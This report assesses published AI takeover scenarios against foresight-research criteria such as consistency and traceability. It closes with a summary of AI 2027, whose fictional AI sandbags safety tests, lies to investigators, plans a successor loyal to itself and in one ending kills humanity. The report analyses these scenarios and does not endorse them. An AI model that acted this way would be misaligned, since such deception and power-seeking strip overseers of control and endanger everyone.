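# How well published AI takeover and transition scenarios meet the quality criteria of foresight research

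## What a scenario is and how foresight researchers judge one

Foresight researchers define a scenario as a narrative description of a possible future, including the outside forces that bring it about. Military planners, companies and governments have written scenarios since the 1950s to prepare for events that nobody can forecast with confidence. More recently, people have written them about artificial intelligence. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of a race to build machines more capable than people, is among the best known. Others describe a sudden takeover by AI, a slow loss of human control or an economic crisis. Nobody can yet check most of what these scenarios describe, but foresight research has criteria for judging how well an author has built a scenario, whether or not it later comes true.

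### From RAND to Shell

The word "scenario" comes from the theatre, where it meant an outline of the plot with instructions for scene changes and stage devices. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American defence research organisation, used it for his hypothetical stories of war and escalation. According to *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019), the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name after Hollywood had replaced it with "screenplay", and Kahn liked it because it emphasised creating a story or myth more than forecasting. Kahn and Anthony Wiener later described scenarios as a means of "attracting attention to causal processes and points of decision". According to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), RAND researchers used scenarios from the late 1950s to describe states of the world in which a weapon or a strategy would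 have to perform.

Pierre Wack developed scenario planning for business at the oil company Shell in the 1970s and described it in two 1985 articles. His work led to an approach called intuitive logics, in which groups discuss causes and effects instead of running computer simulations. In its most common form, planners look for driving uncertainties, which are open questions whose answers largely determine which future comes about. They pick the two that seem most important and uncertain, then combine two possible answers to each to get four futures. For AI, the two questions might be whether machines soon take over AI research and whether governments restrict the most powerful systems.

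### A definition in six parts

Writers on scenarios have complained for decades that nobody agrees what a scenario is. Spaniol and Rowland put the complaint to the test. They searched a library of works going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are", found 405 passages, and kept the 77 that gave a usable definition. Then they took the most frequent words, 378 mentions in all, and sorted them into six groups. The definition that came out has six parts:

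1. A scenario concerns the future.
2. It describes external forces, largely outside the control of the people who will use it.
3. It is possible, plausible and free of self-contradiction.
4. It takes the form of a story or narrative description.
5. It belongs to a set that its authors prepared systematically.
6. It differs in some meaningful way from the other members of that set.

Some parts of the definition have much more support than others. Words about the future account for 100 of the 378 mentions, while words about difference between scenarios account for only 23, or 6%. A lone AI story therefore fails to meet the part with the least support. The word count, drawn mainly from the intuitive-logics tradition, measures how authors use the term, so it is no evidence that scenarios with all six parts serve their readers better.

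The second part of the definition is hard to apply to AI. The speed of AI research is an external force to a labour ministry, but a company that builds AI helps to set that speed. A story about the company's own choices is therefore closer to a plan than to a scenario as Spaniol and Rowland define it.

### Prediction, exploration and recommendation

*Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures* (Gall, Vallet and colleagues, 2023) adopts a classification by Börjeson and colleagues that divides scenarios into three types. Predictive scenarios describe what will happen, exploratory scenarios what could happen, and normative scenarios how people could reach a chosen goal. A predictive AI scenario might name 2029 as the year in which machines do most scientific research. A set of exploratory scenarios would describe what could follow if that happens and if it does not. A normative scenario might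 start from a world in which people have kept control of powerful AI, then work backwards to the laws and treaties that made this possible.

Exploratory and normative scenarios overlap. Kosow and Gaßner (2008), in *Methods of Future and Scenario Analysis*, point out that every author has to choose which factors to study and which outcomes to develop, so even an exploratory scenario is at least implicitly normative. Many projects deliberately combine the two types. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) draws a different distinction, between scenarios that help planners think broadly about risks and opportunities and those that aid one specific decision. An exploratory AI scenario can serve either purpose but needs different contents for each.

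### The criteria

Six criteria recur in the literature: consistency, traceability, relevance to decisions, differentiation, plausibility and challenge.

Consistency means that the parts of a scenario do not contradict one another and that each event has a sufficient cause within the story. Kosow and Gaßner give the example of a water scenario in which research on drinking-water technology declines while the technology itself advances rapidly. An AI scenario is inconsistent in the same way if export controls cut a country's laboratories off from advanced chips in spring and one of those laboratories trains the world's largest model in autumn, with no explanation of where it got the chips. Introducing a smuggling network early enough in the story would fix this.

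Nobody can test a story about the future by observation, so Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, treats consistency as a substitute for empirical validation and a safeguard against arbitrariness. This safeguard has a drawback, whether planners apply it by intuition or by formal calculation. The European Environment Agency reports an argument that the standard two-axis method tends to exclude surprising developments because they look inconsistent or logically impossible. A critic who claims that an AI narrative contradicts itself therefore has to show that two events cannot both occur, not just that they seem odd together.

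A scenario is traceable if a reader can follow how its authors got from evidence and assumptions to the story. Kosow describes traceability as a substitute for participation, because people who did not help build a scenario can decide whether to use it only if its authors disclose what they assumed, how they combined those assumptions, and where they were unsure or disagreed. For example, a scenario that dates the automation of AI research to 2029 is traceable on that point if its authors give the trend behind the date, explain why they expect the trend to last, and mention that one of them would have said 2033.

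Using a quantitative model does not guarantee that a scenario is transparent. Kosow cites work on simulation models, some of them public, that rested on hundreds of implicit assumptions outsiders could not easily see. Only specialists may therefore be able to trace the reasoning in an AI forecast, even if its model is published.

Relevance depends on what a reader can do with the scenario. A minister can use an AI scenario that shows at which point a licensing rule would still have changed the outcome, but would get little help from one that begins when machines already govern the world. In *Software-Engineering-as-an-Artifact* (Frattini, Feldt and Lenberg, 2026), four software engineering managers assessed a scenario about the automation of their field, and one of them similarly found the pathway more relevant than the end state. According to the European Environment Agency, managers may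 also reject scenarios that contain threats without any viable response. Their rejection is not evidence that the threats are unreal, so a bleak AI scenario can do badly on relevance and still be plausible.

Differentiation means that the alternatives in a set should differ in structure. Three stories in which the same AI system escapes and seizes power, in 2028, 2031 and 2035, don't meet this criterion because only the dates differ. A better set might contain one future in which AI automates AI research and progress accelerates, another in which progress stalls for lack of electricity, and a third in which the technology works but spreads slowly through the economy. Gall and colleagues warn that two alternatives tend to produce either-or thinking, and twenty are more than a designer can work with.

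### Plausibility and probability

Foresight researchers distinguish plausibility from probability, although in ordinary speech "plausible" often means "fairly likely". They differ on what makes a scenario plausible. Kosow and Gaßner require only that a development be conceivable and not impossible. In *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013) set a stricter standard, under which a scenario is sufficiently plausible when it holds enough evidence to count as "occurrable". They distinguish this from probability, consistency and desirability.

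Their version is more useful for AI, where almost anything is conceivable. A story in which AI agents steal passwords and use them to rent computing power passes, because people already commit that crime using methods available to software. A story in which a program on a single laptop builds a thousand factories in an afternoon fails, because nothing known about construction or energy supply suggests how it could happen. The laptop story might still be free of contradictions, but according to Kosow, consistency is necessary for plausibility, not sufficient.

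Plausibility and probability drift further apart as a story grows longer. Take an AI takeover story with ten successive steps: a laboratory automates its research, the resulting system conceals its aims, the laboratory deploys it anyway, and so on. Suppose a well-informed reader gives each step an 80% chance, given that all the earlier steps have happened. The chance of the whole story is then the product of the ten:

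0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

If each step in a ten-step story has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has about an 11% chance. The odds fall below even at the fourth step, to 41%. For a ten-step story to be as likely as not, each step would need a chance of about 93%. Adding detail can make a story more convincing, but each uncertain detail lowers the chance that all of it will happen.

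Each 80% figure is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If the early steps help to cause the later ones, a reader who estimates every step in isolation and multiplies the results will get a figure that is too low. The 11% is the chance of one exact route to a takeover, not of takeover by any route. Five mutually exclusive routes, each with an 11% chance, would together make a takeover slightly more likely than not. The calculation is therefore a reason to doubt that events will follow the detailed story, but not to conclude that takeover is improbable.

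A figure of 11% is acceptable for an exploratory scenario. Frattini and colleagues acknowledge that passing a plausibility test proves little, calling it "a deliberately low bar". Three of the four managers they interviewed rated their scenario five out of five for plausibility, and the fourth rated it two. The researchers take these ratings as evidence that the interviewees did not dismiss the scenario, but not as a measure of how likely it is.

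### Challenge and the default future

A scenario meets the criterion of challenge if it makes its intended readers question something they took for granted. An evaluator must therefore first find out what those readers assumed. Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, call this the "ghost scenario", the often unstated picture of the future on which an organisation's current strategy rests. A plainer name is the default future.

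Planners can identify an organization's default future by studying what its executives expect. In early 2025 the strategy team at Unum Ltd., the British arm of an American company that sells employee benefits, reviewed a survey of the company's executives and interviews with them. Most executives expected current trends to continue, with AI moderately disrupting the job market. A workshop then built alternatives around two uncertainties: whether AI would mainly displace workers or create highly skilled jobs, and how far the government would intervene. The final set included the default future and three contrasting scenarios.

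The scenario of a Britain in 2040 with widespread unemployment caused by AI challenged those executives. It would not have challenged researchers who already expect machines to do most work. They would be uncomfortable with a scenario in which AI creates more skilled jobs than it destroys.

Readers within a single profession can differ almost as much. The managers Frattini and colleagues interviewed rated the novelty of the automation scenario 3, 5, 4 and 2 out of 5, and the manager who gave it a 2 gave its more distant end state a 5. Two of the four said parts of the industry were already moving that way. The sample is small, and one researcher both presented the scenario and collected the ratings, so they don't reliably measure how novel the scenario is, but they do show that informed people start with different expectations about the future.

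The common complaint that an AI narrative only "restates existing views" is a claim about a particular audience, even when the critic names none. A narrative may repeat what people who follow AI research every week already think and still be new to a parliamentary committee. Evidence for the complaint would have to come from the audience in question, through surveys, interviews or strategy papers. The Unum team had such evidence because it worked for one company. An essay on the open web has no such fixed readership, so the critic has to say whose assumptions are at issue. Professional planners can also fail to go beyond existing views. The European Environment Agency cites a 1999 review of 20 scenario studies on American national security, all of which tended to extrapolate the concerns of the day.

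### Where the published lists agree

Ian Wilson published an influential list of five criteria in 1998, and Kosow and Gaßner drew on it for their own list in 2008. Newer lists come from several fields. In software engineering, Frattini and colleagues used six criteria. They took five from the literature on scenarios and added desirability because the managers they interviewed could help to bring the scenario about. In security research, *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility* (Dhami, Wicke and Onkal, 2022) assesses a technique that intelligence analysts use, on a list that begins with completeness and context, and *Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique* (Önkal and Dhami) assesses scenarios about migration.

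| Criterion | Wilson (1998) | Kosow and Gaßner | Frattini and colleagues | Önkal and Dhami |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Consistency | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as coherence |
| Relevance to decisions | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as relevance |
| Challenge | Yes | No | Yes, with novelty | No |
| Differentiation | Yes | Yes, as distinctness | Yes, in another sense | No |
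| Traceability | No | Yes, with transparency | No | Yes, as transparency |
| Completeness | No | No | No | Yes |
| Desirability | No | No | Yes | No |

Plausibility and consistency appear in every column, and Kosow and Gaßner call them decisive for a scenario's credibility. The lists differ on the other criteria. Wilson asked whether a scenario would help with a decision and unsettle the people making it. Kosow and Gaßner, who concede that their criteria lean heavily toward science, put more weight on whether outsiders can check the reasoning.

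Distinctness and differentiation, which the table shows as agreeing, overlap only partly. Kosow and Gaßner use "distinctness" to mean that the alternatives in a set differ from one another. Frattini and colleagues use "differentiation" to mean that a scenario differs from current paradigms, which is close to the criterion of challenge. A single AI story could therefore meet the differentiation criterion, but distinctness can only be judged across a set of scenarios.

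Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller find that the field has no common understanding of which criteria to use in assessing futures studies, and Kosow adds that the existing lists often define their terms weakly. No one has shown that scenarios that score well do more good. The European Environment Agency reviewed 52 studies and found little compelling evidence for the large benefits that practitioners claim. Only one of the studies measured organisations' performance, and it found that scenario use was associated with higher profits in two British industries. The criteria are based on argument and professional experience, so each one needs its own justification.

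### Forecasts and recommendations

An author who sets out to predict may fairly object to being judged by the standards for exploratory scenarios. A forecast is meant to describe the single most probable future, and it is tested against what happens. A recommendation is meant to show how to reach a goal. Some foresight research supports the objection. Gall and colleagues note that predictive scenarios do not meet the requirement of meaningful alternatives, and they assume that exploratory and normative scenarios also need different standards. Wiek and colleagues hold that the criteria for knowledge about the future can depend on what the knowledge is for.

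Kosow and Gaßner, by contrast, present their criteria as valid whatever the scenario's goal and type. That cannot be true of all six, since distinctness does not apply to a single projection, but it is true of consistency, plausibility and traceability. Consistency is always necessary because neither a forecast nor a plan can be realized if it contradicts itself. Plausibility is too, because whatever an author predicts or recommends must be possible. Traceability is necessary because readers who cannot see the reasoning have only the author's word for the conclusion.

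The other three criteria depend on the scenario's purpose. Differentiation applies where an author offers alternatives, including a forecast with more than one ending. Challenge is a strength in an exploratory scenario, but a forecast that confirms what everybody expects may be correct. Relevance matters for all three types in different ways. A forecast should give early and specific warning, an exploratory set should show the choices, and a recommendation should state who should do what. Some purposes also add further tests. An 11% chance of happening is a serious weakness in a story that its author presents as what will happen, and a recommended future has to be desirable.

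Even a narrative presented as a forecast needs to address uncertainty. Kosow and Gaßner consider trend extrapolation on its own appropriate only for very stable trends, such as demographic ones, or for horizons of about one to three years. An AI forecast that covers a decade of rapid technical change meets neither condition. Its author may still develop a single future, but readers then need to know which driving uncertainties could break the trend and roughly where the story would change if they did.

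## How the criteria are applied to AI narratives

In the first half of 2020, consulting firms, think tanks and public bodies published hundreds of Covid-19 scenarios. Crawford and Wright (2022), in *The value of mass-produced COVID-19 scenarios*, assessed 213 of them using a single list of features. Their study is the closest precedent for grading AI narratives, which also come from many authors and are mostly read by people those authors have never met.

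### The Covid-19 precedent

Crawford and Wright began with 262 candidates and used Spaniol and Rowland's six-part definition to decide which were scenarios. They relaxed the definition in one respect, counting a single scenario as a set because so many authors had published only one. AI narratives need the same allowance, because several of the best known contain only one scenario.

Each scenario then got an 11-point profile. Four points covered the process: who wrote the scenario, whether decision-makers from the affected community took part, how the authors gathered information, and whether they later revisited their work. The other seven covered the content, including how many scenarios appeared together, how complex they were, and whether the authors drew implications for action.

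The results on process were mostly poor. Arm's-length authors wrote 77% of the scenarios. Crawford and Wright use that term for people who worked independently of the organisations concerned and were neither field experts nor scenario facilitators. Decision-makers took part in only 25 scenarios, from five publications. One of the five was a set of scenarios for Glasgow that academics wrote with members of the city's chamber of commerce.

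The content was more mixed. About 63% of the scenarios explored possible futures without building in what their authors wanted to happen, which Crawford and Wright count as a strength in a crisis. But 83% were simple, often a single paragraph or a few bullet points. The most common number in a publication was three, usually a best case, a worst case and something in between. Sixteen of the 43 publications included implications for action. (The paper gives this as 7.5%, which is the 16 publications divided by the 213 scenarios. As a share of publications it is 37%.)

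Only five organisations revisited their scenarios as the pandemic went on, and one of them, the accounting firm PwC, updated the data in its report but repeated its two scenarios word for word. Some other publishers seemed to delete earlier versions when they replaced old web pages, so Crawford and Wright had to email authors and search an internet archive. The same problem can arise with AI forecasts. When an author moves a date from 2027 to 2030, readers can learn from the change only if they can still see the old date and the reason for moving it.

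Crawford and Wright argue that participation makes scenarios more useful to the people they concern, and illustrate this with word counts. The most frequent words in 48 general scenarios by the Economist Intelligence Unit included "countries", "global" and "economy". In scenarios that decision-makers had helped to write, they included "students", "patients" and "port". This is weak evidence for the effect of participation, since a scenario about hospitals will mention patients whoever writes it. Crawford and Wright also could not find out whether any of the 213 scenarios had affected its readers, so their profiles describe only how well the scenarios were made.

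The arm's-length category doesn't transfer well to AI. An AI researcher who writes about AI is an expert in the field and so falls outside the category, yet an AI takeover would affect nearly everyone, and no author can bring them all into a workshop. Participation is therefore a poor test for AI narratives. Crawford and Wright's method is easier to adopt. They settled on their questions first and then applied the same ones to every scenario.

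### Agreement between raters

Two raters coded the scenarios. They knew scenario planning but not this research, and Crawford and Wright didn't tell them which propositions the study was testing. Each rater coded all the scenarios alone, then the two met for several rounds until they agreed on everything. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed before they met, so a reader cannot tell whether the final agreement came from clear categories or from long discussions.

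Even a raw figure would need care, because raters agree some of the time by luck. Suppose two people grade a pile of AI stories as "met", "partly met" or "not met" without reading them. Each gives "partly met" to 60% and splits the rest evenly between the other two grades. The share of stories on which they would agree is:

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44

Agreement on 44% of the stories would then mean nothing at all. Statistics of inter-rater reliability exist to tell real agreement from this kind.

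In *The Scenario Quality Assessment Method*, Curnin, Brooks and Brooks (2025) drew a framework of criteria from the foresight literature, added creativity as a criterion, and designed a method for judging scenarios used in crisis management. Before using it on a larger body of scenarios, they tested its inter-rater reliability with scholars and practitioners, and they report that this test verified the method. The result is encouraging for the idea that people can grade scenarios consistently. It is less helpful for AI scenarios, because raters may hold strong and opposed views about AI before they start reading. Two raters who both expect an AI takeover could also agree on a grade that a third would dispute.

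The hopeful and disastrous endings of an AI story may deserve different grades. Önkal and Dhami report that best-case, worst-case and baseline scenarios that people produced with the same technique differed in quality.

### Earlier assessments of AI scenarios

One web search and two searches of a preprint archive in late 2026 found no work that scores the popular AI narratives against foresight criteria. The searches could easily have missed one, but they did find several works that come close.

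*Stress-testing university AI governance* (2026) is the nearest in form. It develops 15 scenarios about AI in universities, from help with drafting to a system that completes a whole semester's work. It scores each from 0 to 2 on eight criteria, including evidence, distinctiveness and relevance to higher education, and requires at least 12 points out of 16 with no zeros. Every retained scenario scored 15 or 16. Such a screen can catch a bad scenario before publication, but scores this close together give almost no indication of which remaining scenarios are better. The writers also scored their own scenarios, so they had a stake in the result.

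Others have examined published AI narratives without a common list of criteria. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) looks at the mechanisms in two accounts of gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose control to AI little by little. A newsletter post, *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast #54*, objects that *AI 2027* leaves out the chip factories, data centres and power supply its story would require. That objection might also apply to other narratives in which computing power grows quickly, but a critic who reads only one story has no reason to check.

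A third kind of work uses scenarios to evaluate plans, rather than using foresight criteria to evaluate scenarios. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends evaluating strategies across several plausible futures. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out, step by step, what would happen if a government adopted a given policy. When the organisation, which published *AI 2027*, did this with a plan of its own, it found a gap and added a crash programme on verification earlier in the story. It says this made the scenario more consistent and changed its own policy priorities.

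### A formal test of consistency

The AI Futures Project found its gap by writing and rereading. Cross-impact balance analysis is a more formal way to look for the same kind of gap. Weimer-Jehle published the method in 2006. Researchers now use it mainly in energy, climate and sustainability research, according to the *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab* page of ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart research centre that developed the method.

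The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* describes a way to test whether a scenario is consistent. Analysts first list the factors that matter and the states each factor can take. They then fill in a matrix with numbers for how strongly each state of one factor promotes or hinders each state of another, which can come from published research, consulting experts or experienced guesswork. To test a scenario, they add up the influences on every state, given the scenario's states for the other factors. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the state in the scenario has the highest total of that factor's possible states.

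Here is an invented example with three factors. Takeoff is fast or slow. Rivalry between the leading countries takes the form of a race or an agreement. Oversight of AI companies is weak or strong. The weights are made up too:

| Influence of | on takeoff | on rivalry | on oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | – | 2 | 1 |
| Rivalry | 2 | – | 2 |
| Oversight | 1 | 1 | – |

Fast takeoff, a race and weak oversight promote one another, so the weights between them are positive. The weights between slow takeoff, agreement and strong oversight are positive for the same reason. The weights between the two groups are negative. For example, a race adds 2 to fast takeoff and subtracts 2 from slow takeoff.

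Now take a story in which takeoff is fast, but the leading countries reach an agreement and oversight is strong:

| Factor | State in the story | Its total | Total for the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Fast | −2 − 1 = −3 | +2 + 1 = +3 |
| Rivalry | Agreement | −2 + 1 = −1 | +2 − 1 = +1 |
| Oversight | Strong | −1 + 2 = +1 | +1 − 2 = −1 |

Only strong oversight is consistent with the other two states, because the agreement supports it more than the fast takeoff undermines it. The agreement and strong oversight both slow AI development, so nothing in the model explains the fast takeoff. The agreement is also inconsistent, because a fast takeoff pushes countries towards a race more than strong oversight restrains them.

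An author can still tell this story, but has to supply causes from outside the model, or the fast takeoff and the agreement are left unexplained. Takeoff might be fast because somebody discovers a way to get far more out of existing chips. In this example, the discovery would have to add more than 3 points to fast takeoff and take more than 3 from slow takeoff, which makes it stronger than any single influence in the matrix. The agreement needs a smaller push, perhaps from an accident that frightens both governments.

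The result depends on the weights, which people can reasonably dispute. For example, the author might give strong oversight's positive effect on agreement a weight of 3 instead of 1, because inspections give each government evidence that the other is complying. Agreement would then score −2 + 3 = +1, the race would score −1, and rivalry would pass. Takeoff would still fail. The author and a critic would then know that they disagree about one number, which is easier to debate than a general feeling that the story is far-fetched.

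Only two of the eight possible combinations in the example pass: fast/race/weak and slow/agreement/strong. Crawford and Wright warn against pairing a scenario that is bad on every count with one that is good on every count, because reality is rarely all one or the other. An author who keeps only the scenarios that pass could produce a tidy but unhelpful set, particularly if the model has few factors. Tests on real scenarios have also found the opposite problem. The storylines in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* vary widely in consistency under this method, and the set omits several fully consistent futures.

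Time is also a difficulty, because the calculation tests one combination of states, whereas a narrative moves from one combination to another. After two governments sign a treaty, for example, a laboratory could race ahead for some months before inspectors arrive. That combination would fail the test, but a reader should reject it only if the story lets it last for years with nothing to sustain it.

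The popular AI narratives don't include a matrix, and a critic who filled one in would be testing their own assumptions as much as the author's. It makes more sense to apply the reasoning behind the matrix without the numbers. For each important state of affairs in a story, a reader can check which other elements make it more or less likely, and whether the author has given a cause strong enough to decide the outcome.

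### Which uncertainties to look for

A scenario can be consistent even if its author has asked the wrong questions. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* provides a useful list of questions for AI. In it, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace why experts looking at the same evidence disagree so much about when AI will match people at most economically valuable work to three questions, about capability, takeoff and diffusion.

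The capability question is whether existing methods can reach that level with more computing power and data. Some experts think they can, since performance has improved predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude. Others think AI will need new methods, and some of them doubt that present systems could invent those methods. RAND's researchers expect the best evidence to come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train. If those models can handle problems unlike anything in their training data, the view that existing methods are enough will look right.

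The takeoff question is how quickly AI improves after it reaches human level on key tasks. One position is that AI will speed up AI research slightly at first, then modestly, then a great deal, with visible effects at each stage. Another is that automated research could produce years of progress in months or weeks inside a laboratory. A third is that shortages of hardware, data or ideas could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after research is fully automated.

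Authors also use "fast" and "slow" on different scales. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts a takeoff of minutes to days as fast, one of months to years as moderate, and one of decades to centuries as slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano instead calls takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^¼ ≈ 1.19), so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be exceptionally fast by historical standards. Critics who call a story's takeoff too fast need to specify which scale they are using.

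Diffusion concerns how soon new abilities change the economy. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but American factories took two to four decades after they first adopted electricity to show productivity gains across the sector. Sarma and colleagues separate diffusion from takeoff because either can be fast or slow regardless of the other. If progress were rapid inside laboratories but diffusion outside them were slow, governments and the public would have little warning. A scenario that moves directly from a laboratory breakthrough to a changed economy leaves out how the technology spreads, which many economists consider the harder question.

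Alignment difficulty and concentration of power also matter for takeover stories, but the RAND list of three includes neither. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make an advanced system pursue the goals its developers intend. RAND's review can leave this out because it is mainly about timing, but a takeover story has to address it, because the same technology on the same date could produce a disaster or a useful tool depending on how hard alignment is. Concentration of power concerns whether a few companies or governments control the strongest systems, or many do. Sarma and colleagues do cite other RAND work that sorts AI futures partly by how centralised ownership is.

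The review largely assumes that investment and progress continue at some rate and doesn't develop a future in which they stall, so its list is a weaker guide to stories about stagnation. Language models wrote most of the first draft from outlines by the lead researcher. The human team found wrong citations, outdated facts and overstated claims, and then checked every reference. They saw no sign that the errors leaned in one direction, but they acknowledge that different models may share blind spots. That risk matters little here, because the list sorts a public debate whose main works anyone can read. It would matter more if the review were the only evidence for how the debate will end.

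No scenario set can cover every possibility. Five questions with two answers each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, which is more than most readers will read. An author can reasonably fix most of the answers, as long as readers can see which ones are fixed and what would change if they were wrong.

### Five tests and three grades

Of the six criteria in the foresight literature, plausibility and relevance work badly as grades for AI narratives. *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on generating scenario sets with planning software, treats all the scenarios in a set as equally plausible, so plausibility can determine which scenarios are included but can't rank them. Relevance depends on a particular decision, and an essay published online has thousands of readers who face different decisions. This report still discusses both criteria when it covers individual stories. It uses the other four as tests and adds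 a fifth, for driving uncertainties, which a reader can check in the text.

| Test | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Events fit together and have sufficient causes | The main line holds, but a lesser event lacks a cause | The outcome depends on a contradiction or an unexplained event |
| Driving uncertainties | The author names the questions that decide the outcome and shows what other answers would change | The author names some of them, or doesn't follow up the other answers | The story treats disputed answers as settled |
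| Challenge | The story gives its readers good reason to question something important they assumed | It questions a minor assumption, or gives thin reasons | It confirms what they already thought |
| Traceability | Readers can follow the main steps from evidence to story, including the author's doubts | Readers can follow some steps | Readers have only the author's word |
| Differentiation | The alternatives rest on different answers to driving uncertainties | The alternatives differ, but share most of what matters | The alternatives differ only in date or degree, or there are none |

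A single story with no alternatives always gets "not met" for differentiation. Lacking alternatives is hardly a fault in a forecast or a recommendation, but readers can see from the rating that they need to look elsewhere for a range of futures.

Each narrative gets two grades for challenge, one for readers who already expect AI to transform the world soon and one for readers who don't. Expectations differ widely. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median estimate among AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. By early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of about 2033, though for a less demanding definition, and some heads of AI companies expected human-level AI within four years. A story in which machines take over AI research in 2028 and surpass people at everything soon afterwards would challenge the typical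 surveyed researcher. It would be close to what those company heads already expect, and a story in which human-level AI arrives when they expect but barely changes the economy would challenge them more.

These expectations also change, and a similar survey only a year earlier had put the date at 2060. A narrative that was startling when it came out can seem ordinary three years later, partly because some of what it described has happened. The grade for challenge therefore reflects how much the narrative challenged readers' expectations at the time of publication.

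The grades aren't added up into a score, because a contradiction at the centre of a story can spoil it even if it does well on the other four tests. Only one rater assigned the grades, so they are open to the same doubt as Crawford and Wright's codes. A reader who disagrees with a grade can check the reasons for it, especially the event or assumption in the story that the grade is based on.

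## AI 2027, a month-by-month forecast with two endings

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of an American company that automates its own research and builds superintelligence before the end of 2027. A committee has to decide whether to keep using an AI that may be working against its developers. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other the committee chooses to slow down, and people stay in control, although very few of them hold the power. The stated goal is "predictive accuracy", so this is a predictive scenario, though it is unusual for one to have two endings.

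Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI and written an AI scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until the story reached an end. They discarded the draft and started again many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, a form of wargame, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first. For the slowdown ending, they went back to the committee's decision and asked what would most likely leave humans in control, so only the race ending is an unconditional forecast.

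A scenario written by repeatedly asking what is most likely to happen next will contain too few surprises, as Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, it will never be the likeliest next step. But the chance of at least one such event over the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises.

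### From coding agents to a committee vote

The fictional company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50% faster, so a week of work with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. China's leading company, DeepCent, is about six months behind, partly because export controls limit its supply of chips. The Chinese government pools the country's AI research, and in February 2027 its spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2, the numbers that make up the trained model.

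In March OpenBrain's AIs make two breakthroughs, one in how models reason and one in how they learn from their own best work. These produce Agent-3, a "superhuman coder" that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, but the pace of algorithmic progress only quadruples, because experiments still need computing power. By September Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human and speeds up algorithmic progress about 50-fold.

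Agent-4 is also misaligned. Its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks and reliably rewards honesty only where somebody can check the answer. Agent-4 ends up valuing research and its own growth, treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance, and plans to build a successor that will serve Agent-4. Then Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when random noise is added to it, as if it had been holding back. Somebody leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*. In October a committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

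In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to the US government and uses the rivalry with China to get itself deployed in the armed forces. The United States and China both let AI run zones full of robot factories. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them. The successor serves the two AIs rather than their countries. In mid-2030 it kills the remaining humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its factories.

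In the slowdown ending, the vote is 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, questions the copies separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It builds new models that reason in readable English, and has an aligned model by January 2028 and a superintelligence by April. The President meanwhile makes OpenBrain's American rivals sell it most of their computing power. China's AI is still misaligned but weaker, and it agrees to cooperate in return for a share of the resources in space. The committee that controls the American AI could rule indefinitely, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee gives up that power.

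### Which events have causes

Most events in the story have a cause, but the authors also had to stipulate things that could have gone differently.

| Event | Cause in the story | What the authors stipulate |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates coding | More computing power, better training, help from earlier models | How able a model must be before it can replace the engineers |
| Research speeds up 50-fold in six months | Hundreds of thousands of fast copies | Two breakthroughs in one month, and returns that diminish slowly |
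| China stays close behind | Theft of Agent-2, then a spy's reports | That the theft works, and works before security improves |
| Agent-4 turns against OpenBrain | Training that rewards results more than honesty | That its goals leave out human welfare |
| OpenBrain notices | Noise tests and probes of the model's internal activity | That Agent-4 hides its plans badly enough |
| The committee votes | Fear of China against fear of the AI | Which fear wins |

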